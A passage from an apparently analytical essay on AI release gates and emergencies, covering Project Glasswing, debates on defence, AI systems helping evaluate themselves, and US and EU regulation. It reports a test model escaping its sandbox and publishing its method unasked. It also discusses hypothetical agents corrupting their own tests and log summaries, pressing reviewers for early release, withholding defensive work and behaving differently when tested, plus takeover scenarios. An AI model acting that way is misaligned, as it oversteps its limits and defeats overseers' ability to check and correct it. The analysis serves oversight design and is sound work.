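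In one of Anthropic's own tests, an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a secured sandbox after a simulated user told it to try. It emailed the researcher, as instructed, but also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model yet and probably also its riskiest in this respect. The company compared it to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads people up more dangerous mountains. Anthropic urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

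However, some outside users had access to the model while it was still being tested. Some had early versions, which caused the worst incidents, and many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic intended to limit access to Mythos Preview, but a handful of unauthorized users in a private online forum reportedly got in on the day of the announcement and kept using the model, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its suppliers.

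### What the defenders fixed

Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. The model also found a flaw in a line of video software code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Developers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

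Most of the flaws have taken longer to fix. In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Separately, it had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Security experts checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious in these projects. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as it had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

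By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of every severity in 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck (2026) counted 202 fixes among the 2,736 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. That count can't include every fix, since the browser maker Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing the model. Companies can usually repair their own code faster than volunteers can deal with reports from strangers.

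In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the prominent security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "weird" that so few flaws had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of publishing details. His complaint is partly fair. Anthropic has a good reason to wait, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But until it publishes, outsiders can't check most of its claims about how dangerous the model is or how much good the project has done.

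In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations would join the project, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic also said that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. By October it offered three levels of access, and security teams could apply for the level that matched their work.

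Project Glasswing resembles the stories in that a powerful AI was both the evidence of a threat and the proposed remedy. But Anthropic tested the model, limited who could use it and what for, and widened access in steps. This reduces d in the formula, because defenders can start work while testing continues, and L, because fewer people can misuse the model. Partners also didn't have to put Mythos Preview in charge of anything. A person can reproduce a reported flaw before fixing it, but the generals in *Terminator 3* had no comparable way to check what Skynet was doing.

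The comparison is limited because Anthropic held the model back mainly over what people might do with it, not because it suspected the model of having its own goals. Project Glasswing shows that a company can choose a limited release instead of releasing a model to everyone or no one. It is weaker evidence that a limited release would contain a misaligned system, particularly one that could steal its own weights.

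### Can defenders keep up?

If defenders' tools improve as fast as attackers', an emergency may never become so desperate that only an untested system could end it. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that the AI 2027 scenario overlooks this. In its race ending, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though people in the same world can expect cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

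The AIs in that ending kill most people with biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities. Buterin thinks such an attack would probably fail to kill everyone. Better air filtering might reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant infection tests by another factor of 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by another 1.5. Together these would reduce spread by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would also make a quiet attack harder to carry out.

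He is also optimistic about defending against hacking. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder will find plenty of bugs, but if everyone has one, developers can find the bugs before releasing their software. People could guard against AI persuasion with a personal AI that is loyal to them. These defences needn't be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would at least partly fail might deter an AI from attempting it.

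In his reply, Buterin disputes the assumption that only a stronger system can match the threat. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings. He admits that his argument is speculative and works better if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive. It also holds only if the leading AI does not control local defence forces and cannot hack them all at once.

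Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a real conflict would be messier than the one in the scenario, but doubts that the defence would succeed. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal, so nobody has a loyal personal AI. Even if an aligned rival existed, he fears that a six-month lag would be enough for it to lose. Abram Demski, commenting on the same post, adds that the defensive technology would come from AIs, and that all the best ones are working together. Those AIs could fail to build anything that threatened their plans, or build it badly.

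In the same discussion, Yudkowsky objects more generally that people rarely build defences before they need them. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Project Glasswing, which began nine months later, is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic gave defenders the model before releasing it to everyone else. However, the backlog of unfixed flaws partly supports him. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, claiming that a weak AI could fix only superficial flaws, while an AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous itself.

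That dilemma may hold for superintelligence, but AI well below that level can still do useful work. Anthropic's customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale. Each flaw that defenders fix in advance makes the next emergency a little less severe, so taking time to test does less harm. Whether this would be enough against a much stronger AI depends largely on how far ahead that AI is. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thinks a six-month lag might not matter, since an AI would need years to build the factories and other infrastructure for a takeover.

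Davidson also suggests a way to catch an AI that holds back on defence. A company could ask the AI and a group of human experts for separate lists of the 50 most promising defensive projects, and become suspicious if the AI missed a good one. Kokotajlo replies that a misaligned AI could fund many impressive projects and leave out the few that would stop it, and that people would never agree on whether the gaps were evidence of bad intent. Davidson's method would work better where there is a clear right answer, as there often is with software flaws. But if a model deliberately left a flaw out of its report, no one would notice until another tool or an attacker found it.

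## When the system under review advises on its own release

An AI system can take part in its own review in three ways. As a tool, it runs the tests or repairs them when they break. As an author, it produces evidence for the reviewers, such as ratings or summaries of logs. As an adviser, it tells the people in charge how urgently they need to release it.

Larch, the agent with the 30-day test, could do all of these. Its testers might ask it to fix the program that runs the long jobs, and then to summarise 30 days of logs that nobody has time to read. On day 12, it might warn the head of the testing office that the electricity grid will fail by Friday unless she lets it take over. A misaligned Larch could use the repairs or the summary to make the test meaningless, and everyone would believe that the release gate had worked. The warning wouldn't corrupt the test, but it might persuade her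 to end it early.

In the takeover scenarios, the AI mostly acts as an adviser, as Agent-5 does in the weapons scare in *AI 2027*. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in 2026, models worked as tools and authors.

### Repairing the tests and rating the work

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it, and that hurried teams might accept code changes they didn't fully understand. Even a fix made without bad intent can change a result. If a test crashes in some runs and the fix excludes those runs, the score covers only the runs that finished.

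Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, for two reasons. It believes that models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence may have come from tests that the model helped repair. But Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings and observed its behavior in pilot use, and outside testers made their own assessments.

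Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 contains a better answer. It claims that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment, and METR (2026) reviewed this claim. If it is right, it matters much less who repaired the tests. However, the claim depends on a limit to the model's abilities, so it will be harder to defend for each more capable model.

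People still made the decision about Opus 4.6. Anthropic's specialist teams reported on its capabilities, another internal team criticised their report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards the release required. Automated tests could no longer easily rule out that the model could fully automate a junior researcher's work, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. A persuasive model might influence the employees whose opinions are used as evidence.

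In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, using its own models to make the ratings. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

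The index is not a release gate, but companies and governments could use such figures to decide when stricter safeguards are needed. A model that underrated its own contribution could therefore delay those safeguards.

Outsiders can check a company's account of its own progress, though slowly. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

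METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a criticism of Anthropic's report and doesn't show that Claude's ratings were wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, so readers can't fully check METR's reasoning.

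### How much the advice is worth

Suppose a system under review says "release me now". Reviewers can work out how much more they should trust it:

posterior odds of alignment = prior odds of alignment × (chance that an aligned system would say this ÷ chance that a misaligned system would say this)

The prior odds are the reviewers' odds that the system is aligned before they hear its advice, and the posterior odds are the odds they should hold afterwards. If they start out 90% confident, the prior odds are 9 to 1.

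If aligned and misaligned systems are equally likely to ask for immediate release, the ratio in brackets is 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 and the reviewers have learned nothing about the system. If an aligned system would ask 60% of the time and a misaligned one 20%, the ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 27 to 1 and the chance of misalignment falls from 10% to just under 4%.

A ratio of 3 would be useful, but it requires a misaligned system that usually keeps quiet about something it wants, perhaps to avoid looking suspicious. But once reviewers started to find the request reassuring, a misaligned system would have good reason to make it as often as an aligned one, and the ratio would fall back towards 1.

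The ratio could also be below 1. An aligned system might usually recommend finishing the test and ask for immediate release only 20% of the time. If a misaligned one asks 60% of the time, the ratio is one third and the odds drop to 3 to 1, so the request should make reviewers more worried.

Officials might still learn something about the emergency from advice that reveals nothing about the system. Suppose release is urgent in half of the cases when officials ask. An aligned system says so in 90% of the urgent cases and, by mistake, in 10% of the others. A misaligned system always says so. The table shows what officials should conclude when the system tells them release is urgent.

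| Chance that the system is misaligned | Chance that release really is urgent | Share of false alarms that come from a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 2% | 88% | 17% |
| 12% | 81% | 58% |
| 50% | 63% | 91% |

If the chance of misalignment is 2%, the advice is almost as good as an honest expert's. But officials need a way to know that the chance is 2% and not 50%, and the system is advising them to skip the test that was meant to help them find out. The 12% row matches the earlier example in which the system may have caused the crisis. Most of the false alarms in that row come from a misaligned system, so when the advice is wrong, following it is usually dangerous as well as unnecessary.

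The advice amounts to a claim that d, the daily loss from waiting in the formula for whether a test is worth its delay, is high. Officials can often estimate d from hospital records or grid operators' data without asking the system.

### Systems that recognise a test

Reviewers might try to measure the ratio instead of guessing it. They could stage an emergency, put an ordinary model and a deliberately misaligned one through it, and count how often each asks for release. The result would be informative only if the models took the emergency to be real.

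Models can often tell when they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI published an experiment in which they trained OpenAI models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. After the training, the models acted covertly much less often in tests, but they also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that models acted covertly less when they thought they might be in a test, and couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

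Anthropic later tried to remove the effect in a test of Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising an evaluation. The model then cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions and misuse, but other results changed little. This suggests test recognition hadn't distorted the results much, at least in ways the method could detect. Test recognition may matter more for later models such as Mythos Preview, which often seemed to consider whether it was being tested.

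A system that recognises drills could give cautious advice in all of them. Officials would then trust it in a real emergency because of its record in drills, which is weak evidence of how it behaves outside them.

### Can an AI talk reviewers round?

Advice can change people's minds even if it carries little information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Their partner was an AI or a human trying to persuade them or, in a control group, an AI chatting about something non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

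The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI raised it by another 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away some of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation to Save the Children by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

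The experts in these experiments competed with the AI to persuade online survey participants. The results therefore don't show that an AI could talk a panel of safety specialists into a release, since the specialists would know the subject and would know they were dealing with an AI.

Neither knowing the issue well nor knowing that the advice comes from an AI seems to be much protection, though. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Perhaps a panel's strongest protection is that it has reason to be suspicious, but the experiments did not test this.

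An AI could reverse a committee's 6–4 decision by persuading two members of the majority. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Committee members persuaded by a system to release it may also change their minds back, but by then the system may be running on thousands of computers.

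The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It replied almost instantly, averaging 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell who was making things up.

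Reviewers who have to hear from a system could therefore limit it to one page and check every claim before they vote. That would reduce its advantage, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

### Can reviewers manage without AI?

People can't read fast enough to keep AI out of its own review entirely, though that would be simplest. Raj reports that in August about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. The company's monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached human reviewers. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two in every 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Human code review has also become the bottleneck in Anthropic's programming, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

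Outside reviewers have the same difficulty. METR published its conclusions about the July 15 models on November 5, and by then Anthropic had finished training two newer ones.

This is a good argument for using AI to run tests and sort through logs. It doesn't support asking the candidate system when it should be released, because that advice doesn't reduce how much reviewers have to read, and they could work just as fast without it.

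Reviewers could use a different developer's model for the testing itself, since it is less likely to share the candidate's goals. But models from different companies learn from much of the same data and may have the same blind spots. A company would have to show its most secret system to a competitor's product, and Anthropic was unwilling to let METR publish details that might help competitors. A misaligned candidate could also cast suspicion on the model reviewing it, as Agent-4 does to Elara-3 in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario.

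Reviewers could also rely only on claims that a person can check without the candidate's help. If Larch reports a bug in its own test, a tester can reproduce the bug, and Larch's motive doesn't matter. A summary is harder to check. Suppose Larch reports that its logs contain no sabotage, and a tester reads 300 of them at random. If 1% of the logs contain sabotage, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the rate is one in 47,000, the rate at which Anthropic's monitor blocks its agents' decisions, her chance is less than 1%.

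A rule could bar the candidate from advising on the timing of its release. Reviewers could still ask Larch how it would run a substation, but grid operators would tell them how close the grid was to failing, and a named official would certify the emergency. If the candidate is the best forecaster available, reviewers would lose its forecasts. An older model that has already passed its own review could take over, though probably less well.

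Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because advice can arrive through unofficial channels. Even if the head of the testing office never asks Larch for its opinion, the official who briefs her on the emergency may have used Larch to write the briefing.

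## Which government gates on frontier AI exist to be suspended

Larch's testers could forbid its use, but as of December 2026, no official in the United States or the European Union has to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. A president would therefore have no such requirement to suspend in an emergency.

China comes closer to having a government gate on frontier AI. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before offering many generative AI services to the public. That review mostly concerns content and doesn't cover a laboratory's internal use of a model, so DeepCent could have used its own AIs without it.

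### Executive Order 14409

The main federal rule is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models pass a certain threshold and become "covered frontier models".

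Agencies also had to design a framework for working with developers. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and help officials choose those partners.

All of this is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. If officials found a serious problem on day 20, they could warn the developer, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. The order has no emergency exception, and none is needed because a developer in a hurry can skip the review.

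Even a developer that takes part could use a dangerous model internally long before the review. The 30 days come before release to outside partners, so OpenBrain could have fully complied with the order while using Agent-4 to run its research.

The benchmark also measures the wrong thing for a takeover scenario. Agent-4 would surely have qualified as a covered frontier model, but a hacking score doesn't show whether a model is misaligned. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says federal policy appears to have shifted from making AI systems themselves safe to protecting against cyberattacks and other outside threats. It adds that the review could miss risks if major developers don't take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review window is too short.

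Nobody outside the government can easily correct a mistake in the benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors because they don't depend on money from AI developers.

### From 90 days to 30

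*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Trump was due in May to sign a draft with a longer review window of 90 days, in front of the leading AI companies' executives. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned him that morning and reportedly passed on fears that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead.

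Twelve days later, Trump signed the 30-day version. An even earlier draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The race with China therefore weakened a check on frontier AI, as it does in the takeover scenarios, but it did so while officials were still drafting the check. They set a shorter time period in the final text, without an emergency or a suspension order.

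The shorter window isn't necessarily worse. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but acknowledged that 90 days is a significant delay in a fast-moving field, and that the government might not have enough staff to use the time. Companies had recently released six models in three months, and with a 90-day window, all six could have been under review at once.

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalised its voluntary AI testing framework. It didn't publish the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still hadn't published the framework in October. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

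The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train its model on questions it had seen. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Secrecy also makes a suspension harder to detect. If officials dropped half of the benchmark during a crisis, the public would have no earlier version to compare with the new one.

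Federal policy has changed little since. Trump signed another order on September 29, but it mainly directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and puts no obligations on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The White House accord that six technology companies signed that day is voluntary.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

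SB 53 therefore covers internal use, which the federal order does not. But California officials don't approve the framework or the model. A company could publish an alarming report about its own model, release the model the same day, and still comply fully with the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure and incident reports. Even a state ban on releasing unreasonably risky models wouldn't create a release gate unless an official had to agree beforehand that the risk was reasonable. Otherwise, the developer would judge the risk itself, and a court would consider the question only after the release.

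California's governor can suspend regulatory statutes in a declared emergency when complying with them would hinder the response. Suspending SB 53 this way would delay some reports, but it wouldn't lead to any model being released, because the law doesn't block releases.

Congress could weaken state rules for longer than an emergency could. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping any state law that protects people more than the federal law would.

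### Europe's rules and Article 46

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems. A model can be built into many products, while a system is the finished product, such as a chatbot or the software that controls a substation.

Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce EU-wide risks, and report serious incidents. They must notify the European Commission about these models, but they don't need its permission to release them.

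Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers to stop a dangerous model, but unlike with a release gate, the model goes on sale unless the Commission acts. If an emergency distracts officials, they may let a dangerous model through.

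High-risk systems do have a gate, a conformity assessment that the provider must complete before putting the system on the market. The assessment checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Article 46 lets a national regulator authorise a particular system before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industry and infrastructure.

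Suppose a storm cuts off power to half of a European country, and the grid operator wants Larch to run its substations. The regulator could authorise this for a limited period while the provider finishes the assessment. It would first have to conclude that Larch meets the Act's substantive requirements, and it would have to inform the Commission and the other member states, which could object. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system first and request authorisation during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. (It isn't obvious how anyone would discard the results of running a substation.)

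Article 46 counts as a waiver because the Act itself provides for the exception, and it is a fairly careful one. Using it also sacrifices less than it seems to, because the providers of most kinds of high-risk system, including those that manage electricity supply, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Even without the waiver, then, no outside tester would have spent 30 days with Larch.

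General-purpose models don't need a conformity assessment, so Article 46's exception doesn't apply to them. If Larch runs on such a model, the regulator's authorisation would cover Larch in that country but leave the model developer's duties unchanged. The EU has also postponed the high-risk requirements, so for now Article 46 is an exception to a gate that isn't in force. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government at war wouldn't need an exception for those.

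| Rule | Duty | Enforcer | Power to stop a release | Emergency exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | None; developers may offer access for up to 30 days | None; the NSA decides which models are covered | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents | Attorney general | No approval step; penalties for violations | None of its own, but the governor has general emergency powers |
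| EU rules on general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most capable, also test it and reduce risks | European Commission | Can restrict or withdraw a model, but need not approve it first | None |
| EU rules on high-risk systems (postponed) | Complete a conformity assessment | National regulators | Yes, for a system that hasn't completed one | Article 46 |

### Is the voluntary review a licence in practice?

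The best objection to this analysis is that it takes the statutes too literally. The Trump administration forced an AI model off the market ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any power to license such models.

The model was Claude Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it had switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

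Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Sacks said that the method could make the model work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. The American and British governments had tested Fable before its launch, but taking part in this voluntary review didn't protect it from the directive.

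The government lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future model releases, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, but by then had limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch it broadly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

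The progressive Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, although none would on its own. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to treat a request as mandatory. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, takes a similar view and calls the system involuntary preapproval. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by contrast, calls the order timid. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because CSIS is judging the order's text, while the other two are judging what officials did after Trump signed it.

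Officials can also use government purchasing to pressure developers. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains how the government could make the review binding without a licensing law. An agency choosing between two AI products might give extra points to the one whose developer took part in the review. Later it might refuse to consider any product whose developer hadn't. Contractors who sell to the agency would then demand the same of their suppliers, so the rule could reach a developer with no government contract.

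Tillipman has a good precedent in FedRAMP, a federal security programme for cloud services that began as guidance, became a practical condition of selling to the government, and eventually entered the law. But her argument about AI is mostly a forecast. A purchasing rule also affects only what the government and its contractors buy, so a company can still sell a model to everyone else or use it for its own research.

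The legal basis for the export controls is also uncertain. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. But Fable users send and receive text without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to say Anthropic has released its technology to them, particularly because the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

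The department could answer that users can train a rival model on Fable's replies (distillation). The essay counters that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in America as an export. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and finds the legal framework plausible on its face. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

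### What a crisis would remove

The events of June show that the US government can stop a release when it wants to. Anthropic obeyed within hours, despite any weaknesses in the legal case, and OpenAI held back without an order. Section 3(c) therefore does not mean that developers can ignore the government.

But this power doesn't closely match the gate that the takeover scenarios depend on. Officials intervened over what customers might get Fable to do, not over whether it had goals of its own, and they did so after it was on sale. The order also affected internal use, but only by foreign staff. A similar order at OpenBrain would have let its American researchers keep using Agent-4, and might have barred some of the people investigating whether it was misaligned from using it.

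National security officials also used an urgent threat to impose a restriction, whereas in the stories emergencies are used to lift them. In May, 17 days before the Fable order, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned of something like this, arguing that without an orderly process the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach.

A gate that depends on discretion is also easy to open. Lutnick took about two weeks to approve Fable, but no rule required that wait, a particular test, or any approval at all. If a misaligned system offered to defend the electricity grid in a different crisis, he could approve it in an afternoon or just not object. He wouldn't need to suspend anything, so there would be no suspension order on record. Discretion also lets officials treat companies differently. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

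It is therefore mostly true that there is little to suspend. American officials have considerable power over public releases but almost no duty to use it, so an emergency could change how they use that power without any change in the law.

### Bills that would create a gate

Several proposals in Congress would turn some of this discretion into a duty, but none had become law as of early December. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, but Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new laws as uncertain.

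The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, comes closest to a conventional release gate. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to evaluate each model's ability to help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

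If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model anyway. This addresses a reasonable worry that officials might never finish a review. But in a major cyberattack, the NSA's experts would have more urgent work than reviewing new models. The deadline would pass, and the developer could release the model without anyone having decided to suspend the gate.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack, which began in a test with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The bill excludes structured testing from its definition of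 an incident and applies to systems that companies offer to others.

AI companies have also asked for rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, that OpenAI had called for mandatory evaluation before deployment. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding proposal, summarised in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wants mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed testers, and risk assessments that cover internal training and use. Under certain conditions, training could be blocked as well as deployment. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable model to improve future ones.

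If Amodei's waiting period had begun when Agent-4 arrived in September 2027, it would have kept Agent-4 from designing its successor until November or December. To proceed sooner, OpenBrain's leaders would have had to ask the federal government, in the weeks after the memo leaked, to suspend the rule.

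## Company safety rules and gradual erosion

Amodei's proposal is not law, so for now the only release gates that American frontier models regularly have to pass are the ones their own developers wrote. These frameworks share a basic design. The company picks a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, tests new models, and says what it will do if a model reaches the threshold.

### How a test result becomes a decision

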